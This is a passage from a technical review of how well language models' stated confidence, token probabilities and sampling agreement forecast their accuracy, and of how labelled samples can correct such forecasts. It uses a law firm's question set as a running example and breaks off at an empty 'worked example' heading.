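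Mentioning a role in the prompt can change the total a model predicts without changing its accuracy. The researchers described someone called A as an expert or a layman in the subject and asked how many questions A could answer. They also had the models answer the questions while playing each role. All three models predicted a higher total when A was an expert and a lower one when A was a layman, but their own accuracy was similar in every role. If the firm's prompt begins "You are an expert lawyer", the forecast may rise without a matching rise in accuracy.

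### Why answering might raise confidence

The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that producing an answer dominates the process, so the model falls back on a typical confidence regardless of difficulty. The bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found towards a model's own answers would have a similar effect, because a prompt that doesn't ask for an answer gives the model none of its own to favour.

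An older study shows the same increase for single questions. Singh, Devkota and colleagues (2023), in *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models*, had nine models rate their confidence before and after answering 40 questions. Of the 360 ratings at each stage, 162 were high (above 7) before answering and 273 after. The number rose for every model except GPT-4, which gave a high rating to all 40 questions both times and got 15 of them wrong. The study didn't ask for totals, so asking for a total can't have caused the increase.

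### Football, drawings and trivia

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked the same chatbots for their confidence in single answers and for an estimate of their total score, and compared the chatbots with people. They used the chatbots' ordinary web interfaces.

In one study, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard predicted the winners of American football games each week and then estimated how many predictions would be right. ChatGPT was right 66.4% of the time and estimated 67.1%. Bard was right 56.7% of the time and estimated 65.7%. ChatGPT's estimates barely changed from week to week, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, while its accuracy had a standard deviation of 12.5. A steady estimate was reasonable, because with 12 to 16 games a week, chance alone would make accuracy vary by about that much. The near-perfect match between ChatGPT's overall estimate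 and its accuracy was partly luck, since with only 134 predictions the accuracy has a standard error of 4 points.

ChatGPT's totals were accurate even though its confidence in single games barely separated right predictions from wrong ones (AUROC 0.55).

Gemini predicted the winners of nine Oscars 15 times, each time estimating how many it would get right. It got 6.13 right on average, and its average estimate was also 6.13 because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. A typical single estimate was off by 0.8 awards, or 9 percentage points.

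In the other three studies, participants estimated their total score both before and after the task. One used a drawing game with 20 sketches to identify. Another had 22 trivia questions about whether a number was higher or lower than a given value, such as how many baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. The last had 30 questions about sports teams, course ratings and bookstore prices at an unnamed university, so that nobody could look up the answers. The models played the drawing game 30 times and each trivia game 100 times.

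| Task | Participant | Accuracy | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings | ChatGPT-4 | 62.5% | 66.2% | 80.4% |
| Drawings | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.7% | 50.2% | 72.0% |
| Drawings | People | 61.9% | 65.5% | 64.4% |
| Trivia | GPT-4o | 62.8% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| Trivia | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44.6% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| Trivia | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 73.5% | 64.1% | 68.5% |
| Trivia | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 59.8% | 67.1% | 62.2% |
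| Trivia | People | 52.4% | 50.7% | 44.0% |
| University | GPT-4o | 54.3% | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| University | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.6% | 59.2% | 67.5% |
| University | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64.3% | 63.1% | 67.5% |
| University | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.0% | 60.1% | 58.3% |
| University | People | 51.5% | 59.9% | 55.7% |

The models' estimates rose after the task in eight of ten cases, while people's fell in all three. The models' average overconfidence rose from 12 points before the task to 18 after it. This agrees with the answer-free results, although the "before" estimates here are different. The participants had seen a few practice questions but none from the main task, so they had to guess how hard it would be.

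The large number of runs makes the gaps look more certain than they are. Running the same 22 questions 100 times gives a precise estimate of accuracy on those questions, but not on trivia in general. With 22 questions and an accuracy of about 60%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. Cash and colleagues also caution that repeated conversations with one model aren't independent the way different people are.

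### What the models did with failure

Gemini's results in the drawing game are the clearest case of a model failing to detect its own poor performance. It identified fewer than one sketch in 20 on average. Before the main game, it played a practice round of five sketches and was given the right answers, which presumably showed how badly it was doing. It still predicted that it would get half of the sketches right, and after the main game it estimated that it had got 72% right.

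The trivia results are mixed. Claude Haiku's estimates moved closer to its accuracy afterwards in both trivia studies, and Claude Sonnet's did so in one. People's estimates moved further from their accuracy in the first study, where they ended up thinking they had done worse than chance. But Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article from Carnegie Mellon University, reported that only people seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards.

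That result also shows that people broke the coherence condition. The lowest confidence they could state in a single answer was 50%, so their confidences over 22 questions had to add up to at least 11, but their average estimated total was 9.7.

The models' totals are all high enough to be coherent, so the same argument can't show whether they broke the condition. Checking that requires their average confidence per question, which the article gives only in a supplement, for the drawing game and the two trivia studies. For single answers, the main text reports AUROCs and correlations between participants, so it doesn't compare the two forecasts, although the same models made both on the same questions.

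### What a clean comparison would need

The answer-free study changed two things at once when it moved from the plain prompt to its own method, namely the format (single confidences or a total) and the timing (after or before answering). Its quiz prompt helps to separate them, but one combination is missing:

| | Confidence per question | Total for the set |
|---|---|---|
| After answering | Plain prompt | Quiz prompt |
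| Without answering | Missing | Answer-free prompt |

If single confidences without answers turned out to be as accurate as answer-free totals, the total format would add nothing. A test that could settle this would need:

- The same model, questions and answers in all four cells. Otherwise, small differences in accuracy get mixed up with differences in confidence.
- A fresh conversation for each forecast. A model that has just written ten confidences can average them to get its total, and Gigerenzer and colleagues list average confidence as one of the clues that people might use.
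- Several set sizes, since GPT-4o's gap grew when the sets shrank from ten to five. The largest set for which either study asked a model for a single total had 22 questions, which says little about asking for a total out of 400.
- Signed gaps as well as ECE, so that the results for single answers and for sets are comparable.
- Tasks of different difficulty, including some with randomly chosen questions and some with questions chosen to be misleading. The human results suggest that the better format may depend on this.
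- Current models. The newest ones in these studies date from early 2025, and a model that reasons before it replies may work out the answers even when the prompt asks only for an estimate. Its total would then no longer be answer-free.

The firm can try both formats on its own questions fairly cheaply. Asking for answer-free totals on 400 questions in sets of ten takes 40 requests, while collecting the answers and their confidences takes at least 400. If the average confidence is 88% and the answer-free totals average 64%, the forecasts differ by 24 points, so at least one is off by 12 points or more. That is a good reason to pay a lawyer to mark some answers.

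## Comparison with token probabilities and repeated sampling

The law firm could average token probabilities or sampling agreement instead of stated confidence. Many studies compare these signals, but mostly as ways of detecting single errors. They report AUROC or ECE, and neither shows which signal's average is closer to the accuracy. A signal with a higher ECE may still give the better forecast, because its overconfidence on some questions may offset its underconfidence on others. Comparing the forecasts requires the signed gap between each signal's average and the accuracy on the same questions, which few papers report.

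### Both signals on the same questions

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) comes close to this. Its main comparison uses five small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, under five prompts. Token-probability confidence came from a request for a single token, so the model could not reason first, and the model stated its confidence in response to a follow-up request.

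The hardest benchmark was MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. These gaps on MMLU-Pro are in percentage points, averaged over the prompts for which at least 80% of replies contained a readable confidence. The paper reports the first and third gaps, and the second is their difference.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated minus accuracy | Token minus accuracy | Stated minus token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
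| Llama 3.2 3B | 23% | +60 | 0 | +60 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | +61 | +14 | +47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26% | +67 | +34 | +34 |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | +71 | +22 | +49 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16% | +78 | +53 | +25 |

The average token probability was the better forecast for every model, by a wide margin. It was still 24 points too high on average, which at this accuracy is about the error to expect from marking only three answers and using the fraction correct as the forecast. The middle column is also approximate. For three of the models, its figure is larger than the token ECE reported elsewhere in the paper (22 points against 12.5 for Mistral), which is impossible if both figures come from the same answers.

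Gemma's two forecasts, the stated and token averages, were the closest together, but both were less accurate than any other model's. A small difference between the two averages is therefore not evidence that either is accurate.

When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, four of the five stated gaps moved by less than 10 points. Llama's fell from 60 to 32 points, but only one of its percentage prompts produced enough readable replies to count.

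On the four easier benchmarks, token probabilities had no consistent advantage over stated confidence. The difference in ECE was typically near zero or in favour of stated confidence, but for single combinations of model, benchmark and prompt it ranged from 32 points in favour of stated confidence to 30 points in favour of token probabilities. The paper gives signed gaps between average confidence and accuracy only for MMLU-Pro, so we can't tell which signal's average was closer to the accuracy on the easier benchmarks.

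### Normalising over the answer labels

A token-probability average also depends on whether one uses the raw probability of the chosen letter or normalises it by dividing by the total for all the answer letters, as Fu and colleagues do. Suppose a model is likely to begin its reply with "The". It gives "B" a probability of 0.09, the other letters 0.03 between them, and words that aren't answers the remaining 0.88. Its raw confidence in B is 9%, but its normalised confidence is 0.09/0.12, or 75%. Over 400 such questions, the firm would forecast an accuracy of 9% using raw probabilities or 75% using normalised ones.

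Normalising can only raise the average, since the letters' probabilities add up to at most 1. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared the two versions over 125 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt. ECE differed by 15 points on average, and by more than 20 points in 24% of the combinations. In the most extreme case, Mistral 7B labelling film reviews, normalising cut ECE from 89 points to 7. Raising an average that was already too high would have increased ECE, so the raw average must have been far too low.

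The normalised version is usually the sensible choice for a forecast, because the firm will read some letter as the answer even if the model gave some probability to other tokens. But it requires the probability of every letter, and a provider may return probabilities for only a few tokens. Michael and colleagues could see only the five most likely tokens for GPT-4o and gave any missing option a probability of zero. This makes the normalised confidence too high, but only slightly, because the missing options are the least likely ones.

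### Where stated confidence does as well or better

Token probabilities aren't always better than stated confidence on hard questions or with larger models. Michael and colleagues compared the two for GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and stated confidence had a slightly lower expected calibration error (ECE) in most cases. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was also generally better calibrated than agreement among repeated samples for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

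Token probabilities also tended to be higher than stated confidences in this comparison, which matters more for a forecast. GPT-4o's average stated confidence was about 50 points too high on the law school logic puzzles, so a higher average would have been an even worse forecast. On the science exam questions, its average stated confidence was 5 points too low, so a somewhat higher average from token probabilities could have been closer. The comparison gives only ECE for the token probabilities, so it can't confirm either.

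Preference training, which rewards the kind of answer people prefer, probably explains much of this. Suppose that, before such training, a model gives option C a probability of 60% and option B 40% on each of 100 questions, and C is right on 60 of them. Its average token probability for C then equals its accuracy. Preference training may raise the probability of C to 95% on every question. The model still chooses C every time, so its accuracy stays at 60%, but repeated samples agree far more often. The stated percentage is separate text, so it needn't rise by the same amount. A model can give "C" a probability of 95% and then write "Confidence: 75%".

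This explains how stated confidence can catch up with token probabilities, but it doesn't make it accurate. In the six open models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, stated percentages were much worse calibrated than token probabilities, even after instruction tuning. Stated confidence seems to be competitive with token probabilities only in some models, such as GPT-4o in the tests by Xia and colleagues.

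Results for newer models are also mixed. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had eight models score texts from 0 to 100 for qualities such as politeness. They counted a score as right if it was within a set distance of the human rating. On samples of 100 texts from each of four datasets, stated confidence had a lower ECE than repeated sampling for seven of the eight models. For GPT-5-mini, the ECE was 47 points with stated confidence and 65 with repeated sampling. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it was 37 and 43.

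Token probabilities were available for the four small open models, where they had the lowest ECEs, at 19 to 23 points, compared with 38 to 51 for stated confidence. A model that writes "70" could easily have written "65" or "75", so it gives each exact number a fairly low probability, although all three might count as right. This lowers the average confidence of otherwise overconfident models, which may explain the lower ECEs better than self-knowledge does. Wang, Deng and Yang also asked the model whether its score was correct and used the probability of "True" as the confidence. This had an ECE of 37 to 72 points, so two confidences based on token probabilities can give very different forecasts.

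### Token probabilities after written reasoning

If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the probability of the answer token says little about whether the answer is right. Let r be a piece of reasoning the model might write. The probability that the model ends up answering C is

P(C | question) = Σ P(r | question) × P(C | question, r)

where the sum runs over every possible r. The provider returns only the last factor, for the one piece of reasoning that the model happened to write.

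Suppose a model reasons its way to C in 60% of its attempts at a question and to B in the other 40%. Once it has written "therefore the answer is C", it gives the token "C" a probability of 99%, and it does the same for "B" after arguing for B. The user sees 99% either way, although the model would answer C only about 60% of the time. An average of such values would be 99% on almost any task. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that an extremely high probability for "yes" could be fully justified by the words before it. The probability measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning, so it can be just as high when the reasoning is wrong.

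*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) demonstrates this with models that answer questions about images. The researchers had a model reason and answer, then repeat the task with its earlier reasoning and answer still in the conversation. In the first round, the probability was meaningfully spread across possible answers. From the second round on, the probability of the model's answer was close to 1, though accuracy didn't improve. In ordinary single replies, wrong answers also tended to have a higher probability when the reasoning mentioned them more often.

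In *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025), models were more confident in their chosen option when they reasoned first. Their confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones, and standard measures of calibration got worse for most models. Michael and colleagues warn that this problem affects their own comparison, because their prompts asked for reasoning before the answer. Their result may therefore overstate how well stated confidence performs.

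The firm could avoid the problem by requesting only the answer letter, as Karmakar and Chatterjee did. But the average would then forecast the model's accuracy without reasoning, which is often lower than its accuracy with reasoning. Reading the first token of a reply that contains reasoning doesn't work, because that token is usually a word such as "Let" or "The". When the researchers added a step-by-step instruction and still graded the first character, accuracy on a set of school science questions appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. Grading the final answer in the same replies gave between 76% and 81%. Comparing a forecast of 80% with the first-character score would have wrongly suggested 66 points of overconfidence.

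### Average agreement measures consistency

Repeated sampling avoids this problem because each sample contains new reasoning. The share of samples that answer C estimates the whole sum in the formula above. But that sum is the probability that the model answers C, which can be very different from the probability that C is right.

For question i, let qᵢ(a) be the probability that one sampled answer is a, let mᵢ be the model's most likely answer and let tᵢ be the right one. With many samples,

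average agreement ≈ (1/n) Σ qᵢ(mᵢ)

accuracy of a single sampled answer = (1/n) Σ qᵢ(tᵢ)

Average agreement measures only how consistent the model is, because the right answer doesn't appear in the first formula. On every question, the most likely answer is by definition at least as likely as the right one, so average agreement can't be lower than the accuracy of single answers. The two are equal only if the right answer is the most likely one, or tied for it, on every question.

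Small samples add to this bias. If a model chooses between two options at random and the firm takes three samples, all three agree a quarter of the time, and two of the three agree the rest of the time. The average agreement is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 67%, or 75%, even though the model chooses each option only 50% of the time.

Average agreement can also underestimate accuracy if the firm uses the most common answer instead of a single sample. A model that gives the right answer in 70% of its samples on every question has an average agreement of 70%, but its most common answer is always right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found this pattern in base models that reasoned before answering. The same models were well calibrated when they answered immediately and the researchers grouped sampled answers by meaning. Training them further as assistants could break that calibration,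 much as it does for token probabilities.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) provides the largest set of averages. In a graduate course, 53 students ran three models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family on questions from GPQA and AIME, drawing 50 answers to each question. The paper has a single author, the students wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Accuracy in the table is the share of questions whose most common answer was right. Each pair of rows compares two conditions on the same questions.

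| Condition | GPQA agreement | GPQA accuracy | AIME agreement | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 39% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83% | 51% | 51% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, plain prompt | 80% | 52% | 58% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 79% | 58% | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 46% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 46% | 17% |

Average agreement exceeded accuracy in all twelve cases, by 16 to 41 points. It was also a poor guide to which condition was more accurate. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 had higher agreement than the mini version but slightly lower accuracy. Ding repeated this comparison on 48 questions with recorded model versions. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement, but the two models were equally accurate. Step-by-step prompting raised GPQA accuracy by 6 points but left agreement almost unchanged.

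Agreement did rank the two benchmarks correctly every time. It fell by 18 to 43 points from GPQA to AIME, while accuracy fell by 14 to 31. Agreement appears to respond to difficulty far better than stated confidence did on the logic puzzles, but the answer format contributes to the drop. GPQA questions have four options, so even random answers often agree. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can differ in many more ways. Agreement would probably fall if the firm turned multiple-choice questions into open ones, even if the model's knowledge stayed the same.

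### Errors repeated in every sample

Suppose a model answers the firm's 400 questions ten times each:

| Questions | Agreement | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 100% | 240 |
| 80 | 100% | 0 |
| 80 | 60% | 48 |
| All 400 | 92% | 288 (72%) |

In the last group of 80 questions, agreement and accuracy are both 60%. The whole 20-point gap comes from a different 80 questions, 20% of the set, on which the model always gives the same wrong answer. Sampling a hundred times instead of ten wouldn't change the gap.

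How common such errors are depends on the task. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared each answer to 99 trivia questions with three further samples. All three samples repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine wrong answers and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. The study is small and unreviewed, and six repeated errors are too few for a reliable rate. These repeated errors would raise the forecast by only 2 to 4 percentage points, because both models got more than 90% of the questions right.

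The problem was much larger on GPQA. For 77% of the questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer, and Ding found that 48% of those answers were wrong. These errors made up about 37% of all its answers. Each had a confidence of at least 80%, so together they contributed about 30 points of overconfidence.

Repeated sampling can't reveal an error that a model makes consistently, and better models may not solve this problem. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent if a model's main answer and 15 further samples all meant the same wrong thing. They tested nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that pattern continues, self-consistent errors will make up a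 growing share of a model's errors.

Token probabilities also did poorly on self-consistent errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, their AUROC was 0.82 when the wrong answers were inconsistent errors and 0.63 when they were self-consistent. The AUROC of a measure based on disagreement among samples fell from 0.88 to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. AUROC doesn't measure how far an average would be from the accuracy, but errors that leave the confidences high can't lower their average.

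The firm could compare answers from different models instead. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. In an exploratory check, however, Ding found that GPT models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. These results are compatible, because shared errors can be rare and still be more common than chance would predict. Comparing models would expose many repeated errors, but the rate at which two models agree doesn't measure how accurate either one is.

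### How closely stated and token confidence agree

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using eight tasks with fixed answer options. For single answers, the correlation averaged only 0.135, too weak for one measure to substitute for the other.

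A forecast depends on averages, so another of their analyses is more relevant. They averaged each signal within each combination of model, task and prompt, and correlated the averages. The correlation was 0.48 overall, largely because instruction-tuned models had higher values of both signals. It was 0.26 among base models and zero among instruction-tuned models. If both averages tracked accuracy closely across combinations, they would also correlate with each other. So for instruction-tuned models, which are the ones people use, at least one average must be a poor guide to how accuracy varies. One likely reason is that both sets of averages are clustered near the top of the scale.

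Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the two signals agree more on easier tasks. They regressed each task's correlation on its accuracy, adjusted for guessing. The slope, which is unrelated to the difficulty slope, was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.84 to 1.56, so it is not distinguishable from zero. Leaving out one unusual task of the eight, which asks for the funniest misspelling of a name, raises the slope to 1.07, with an interval from 0.08 to 2.06, but this is weak evidence because it depends on removing that task.

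Stated confidence and token probabilities agreed more in larger base models, but in instruction-tuned models agreement stayed flat or fell as size increased, because the token probabilities moved closer to 100%. Praising the model, criticising it or adding an irrelevant remark all raised its stated confidence and weakened the correlation with token probabilities.

An older study shows the two signals missing in opposite directions. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, asked four models to add "certain" or "uncertain" to their answers to Google search questions. They also classed answers as confident if their token probabilities passed a threshold. The share of confident answers can serve as a forecast:

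| Model | Accuracy | Share "certain" | Share past token threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 30% | 81% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 40% | 81% | 31% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 42% | 79% | 36% |

The token forecast is closer to the actual accuracy for every model, but it relied on graded answers. The researchers used a labelled fifth of the questions to choose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and the best threshold varied widely between datasets. The token forecast is also too low for a reason unrelated to the model's confidence. If every answer has a 40% chance of being right, the threshold with the fewest errors rejects them all, so the forecast is 0%. Averaging the probabilities avoids this problem.

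### Combining the signals

Averaging two signals helps if their errors are in opposite directions, but for current chat models, stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples are all usually too high. Meyer and colleagues averaged stated confidence with agreement and found no reliable improvement over stated confidence alone. Stated confidence already had a lower ECE than agreement, at 2.9 points against 6.4 for DeepSeek Flash and 4.8 against 14.4 for Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet got 92% of the questions right, so overconfidence can account for at most 8 of the 14.4 points. Its samples must often have disagreed with answers that were right.

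Ding ranked 50 GPQA questions by stated confidence, by agreement and by the model's judgement of whether its answer was true, then averaged the three ranks. The combined score had an ECE of 13 points, compared with at least 30 for each signal alone. The low ECE is probably a coincidence, because ranks scaled from 0 to 1 average about 50% on any set of questions, and the model's accuracy on GPQA happened to be about 50%.

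The firm's choice depends on how each signal tends to fail as well as on the access and calls it needs:

| Signal | Access needed | Calls per question | Typical direction of error | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 1 or 2 | Too high on hard tasks, sometimes too low on easy ones | Changes little with hidden difficulty, and depends on the prompt's wording |
| Token probability, direct answer | Token probabilities | 1 | Usually too high after instruction tuning, but can be far too low if not normalised | Forecasts accuracy without reasoning |
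| Token probability after written reasoning | Token probabilities | 1 | Too high, often near 100% | Measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning |
| Sampling agreement | Text | 3 to 50 in these studies | Usually too high, but can be too low for the most common answer | Counts an error repeated in every sample as full confidence |

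## Correcting the average with labelled data

The law firm can use marked answers to correct a forecast based on average stated confidence. Marked answers from other tasks, such as published tests with answer keys, show how a model's average confidence usually relates to its accuracy. Using them takes the firm very little work, but the correction works only if the firm's task resembles those tasks. The firm can avoid relying on that similarity by marking some of its own 400 answers, though this takes a lawyer's time.

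### Subtracting the usual gap or fitting a line

With graded results from other tasks, the firm could subtract the mean gap between average confidence and accuracy, which assumes the gap is the same on every task. It could instead fit a line that predicts accuracy from average confidence, which assumes the new task lies on the same line.

The averages that Michael and colleagues found for 11 models on six question sets allow a small test of both. Each row below treats one set as the new task and calculates the corrections from the other five:

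| New task | Accuracy | Average confidence | Mean gap subtracted | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 96.2% | 91.0% | 81.5% | 81.6% |
| SAT-EN | 94.4% | 82.0% | 71.1% | 71.5% |
| BoolQ | 82.0% | 92.4% | 86.0% | 91.6% |
| LSAT-AR | 58.6% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 82.3% |
| LifeEval | 53.4% | 60.6% | 53.6% | 42.7% |
| HaluEval | 52.1% | 68.9% | 63.8% | 63.0% |
| Mean absolute error | | 12.9 points | 12.7 points | 15.4 points |

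Subtracting the mean gap improved the four forecasts that were too high and worsened the two that were too low, so it made almost no difference overall. Correcting with the line did worse than no correction. It failed badly on LifeEval, whose average was lower than the other five, so the line had to extrapolate. A line with a difficulty slope below 1 also magnifies errors in the average, by a factor of about 1.8 in the earlier LifeEval example.

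Six question sets is a small sample, and these differ in subject, format and prompt. A correction learned from a handful of unrelated benchmarks is as likely to make the forecast worse as to improve it. A firm with 50 graded sets of contract questions would probably learn a better one.

### Counting the answers above a threshold

Garg and colleagues proposed a different correction, average thresholded confidence, in 2022. It sets a confidence threshold on a graded task so that the share of answers above it equals the model's accuracy on that task. The forecast for a new task is the share of its answers above the same threshold.

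Suppose a model gives 50 answers on a graded task at 95% confidence, 30 at 90% and 20 at 80%, and gets 80 of the 100 right. A threshold of 85% fits, because the number of answers above it, 80, matches the number correct. On a new task the model gives 30 answers at 95%, 30 at 90% and 40 at 80%, so 60 are above the threshold and the forecast is 60%. The average confidence fell by only 3 points, from 90.5% to 87.5%, but the forecast fell by 20. The method can detect a drop in accuracy that barely changes the average.

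Thresholding assumes that the share of answers above the threshold also matches the accuracy on the new task. This fails if a model is as sure of its wrong answers on the new task as it was of its right answers on the graded one. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was nearly as confident on the logic puzzles as on the reading passages, so the share above any threshold would probably have stayed much too high. Thresholding can also fail when many answers have the same round-number confidence, because there may then be no threshold that fits the graded task.

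### Learning from the whole distribution of confidences

An average discards information about how the confidences are spread. A model that states 80% for every answer has the same average as one that states 100% for half and 60% for the rest, but their accuracies may differ in a predictable way. Fu and colleagues first tested this idea for language models in 2023. They used two sizes each of Meta's open models OPT and LLaMA, ranging from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters. The tasks came from 91 datasets in three collections: MMLU, a mixture of other multiple-choice tasks, and closed-book tasks in which the model writes an answer from memory.

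For each dataset, they sorted the model's confidences and recorded 20 or 100 evenly spaced percentiles. They then trained a small additional model to predict accuracy from the percentiles, using four-fifths of the datasets in a collection, and tested it on the remaining fifth. They repeated this until every dataset had served as a test. The table averages their errors over the four language models, in percentage points:

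| Forecast | MMLU | Other multiple choice | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 6.3 | 9.0 | Not possible |
| Average confidence, temperature scaling | 7.0 | 6.9 | Not possible |
| Average accuracy on the graded datasets | 5.7 | 10.9 | 12.8 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 22.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| Trained model (XGBoost) | 4.7 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

XGBoost combines many small decision trees. Temperature scaling divides the scores behind the token probabilities by a constant, chosen here to make average confidence match accuracy on the graded datasets. It helped the OPT models but raised LLaMA 13B's error on MMLU from 5.1 points to 14.1.

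Fu and colleagues tried three kinds of trained model, and the best of them beat every simpler forecast in 8 of the 12 combinations of language model and collection. The earlier figure of 40 marked answers per task comes from this result. For both OPT models and the smaller LLaMA on MMLU, the most accurate forecast was the average accuracy on the other datasets, which ignores confidence. The OPT models got only about 27% of these four-option questions right, barely more than they would by guessing, so their accuracy hardly varied between subjects and the average was hard to beat. In the remaining combination, LLaMA 13B on the other multiple-choice tasks, uncorrected average confidence was most accurate, with an error of 8.6 points against 11.0 for the best trained model.

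The method assumes that tasks with similar distributions of confidence have similar accuracy, which is false for the two law firms in different countries.

The study took confidence from the token probabilities of models without instruction tuning. Such models tend to be much better calibrated than assistants, which may be why plain average confidence did so well. Hu, Wen and colleagues got less favourable results in a newer benchmark, *On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (AAAI 2026). They tested 12 methods on ten datasets with the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, also using token probabilities. On the seven datasets with fixed answer options, average confidence differed from actual accuracy by 19.7 points on average.

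Their own method measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, for example by the difference between the two most likely ones, and fits a line that predicts accuracy from this uncertainty. When the graded questions came from the same dataset as the new ones, the best lines had an average error of 3.4 points over all ten datasets. (The text gives 0.340 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the results in the paper average 0.0340.) Using the accuracy on the graded questions as the prediction gave an error of 3.5 points, only 0.1 more. The threshold method had an error of 4.4 points in this test, compared with 20 to 38 in the 2023 test, where the threshold was set on one dataset and applied to another.

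Errors grew when the graded questions came from a different dataset. Hu and colleagues report the most accurate method for each pair of datasets. Even that method was off by 24.9 points when it used graded questions from CosmosQA, a reading test, to predict accuracy on a set about summaries. The model's accuracy was 85.7% on the first dataset and 60.7% on the second, so assuming the same accuracy on both would have been about as good. The smallest error between film reviews and Amazon reviews was 3.6 points. A user without labels couldn't know which method was best for a given pair, so errors in practice would be larger.

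No one appears to have published the same kind of test with stated confidence. The small leave-one-out comparison above is a poor substitute, but it gives no reason to expect better results.

### Marking a random sample from the task itself

Suppose the firm has N questions and a lawyer marks n of them, chosen at random. As before, cᵢ is the stated confidence in answer i and yᵢ is its grade, 1 or 0. The firm can add the average error on the marked answers to the average confidence over all the answers:

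estimate = (1/N) Σ over all cᵢ + (1/n) Σ over marked (yᵢ − cᵢ)

Because the lawyer chose at random, the second average has the same expected value as the average of yᵢ − cᵢ over all N questions. So

E[estimate] = (1/N) Σ cᵢ + (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − cᵢ) = (1/N) Σ yᵢ

which is the accuracy. This estimate is unbiased however badly calibrated the model is. If the model raises every confidence by 20 points, the first term rises by 20 points, the second falls by 20, and the estimate stays the same.

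Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) demonstrated it on several real tasks and compared it with treating a model's predictions as true labels. In every demonstration, the confidence interval calculated from uncorrected predictions missed the true value.

Rearranging the formula shows what the confidences contribute:

estimate = accuracy on marked answers + (average confidence over all − average confidence on marked)

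The expression in brackets adjusts for luck in the choice of marked questions. If the model is less confident than usual on those questions, they are probably harder than usual, so the expression raises the estimate.

### How many labels the confidences save

The adjustment can be too large or too small, so the firm should multiply it by a weight λ. A weight of 0 uses only the marked answers, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. The estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance. With many more unmarked questions than marked ones, its variance is

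(1/n) Var(y − λc) = (1/n) [Var(y) − 2λ Cov(y, c) + λ² Var(c)]

This is smallest when λ = Cov(y, c) / Var(c), where it equals

(1 − ρ²) × Var(y) / n

Here ρ is the correlation between confidence and correctness. The estimate from marked answers alone has a variance of Var(y)/n, so using the confidences reduces both the variance and the number of labels needed for a given precision by a fraction ρ². With a correlation of 0.4, ρ² is 0.16, and 84 marked answers with confidences give the same precision as 100 without them.

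Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, derive the same saving for comparisons of machine translation systems. They point out that the automatic scores needn't be on the same scale as the human ones, and that a negative correlation is as useful as a positive one. The firm can therefore put effort ratings like those Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected straight into the formula, without first converting an effort of 4 out of 10 into a probability. The weight will be negative if more effort goes with more mistakes.

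A weight of 1 only adds noise if a model's confidences vary a lot but are unrelated to correctness. For example, if the confidences have a standard deviation of 20 points and the model's accuracy is 70%, the variance of the accuracy estimate would be 19% higher than from marking alone. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a way to estimate the best weight from the data. The estimated weight also has some error, which can be substantial when there are few marked answers.

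### A worked example

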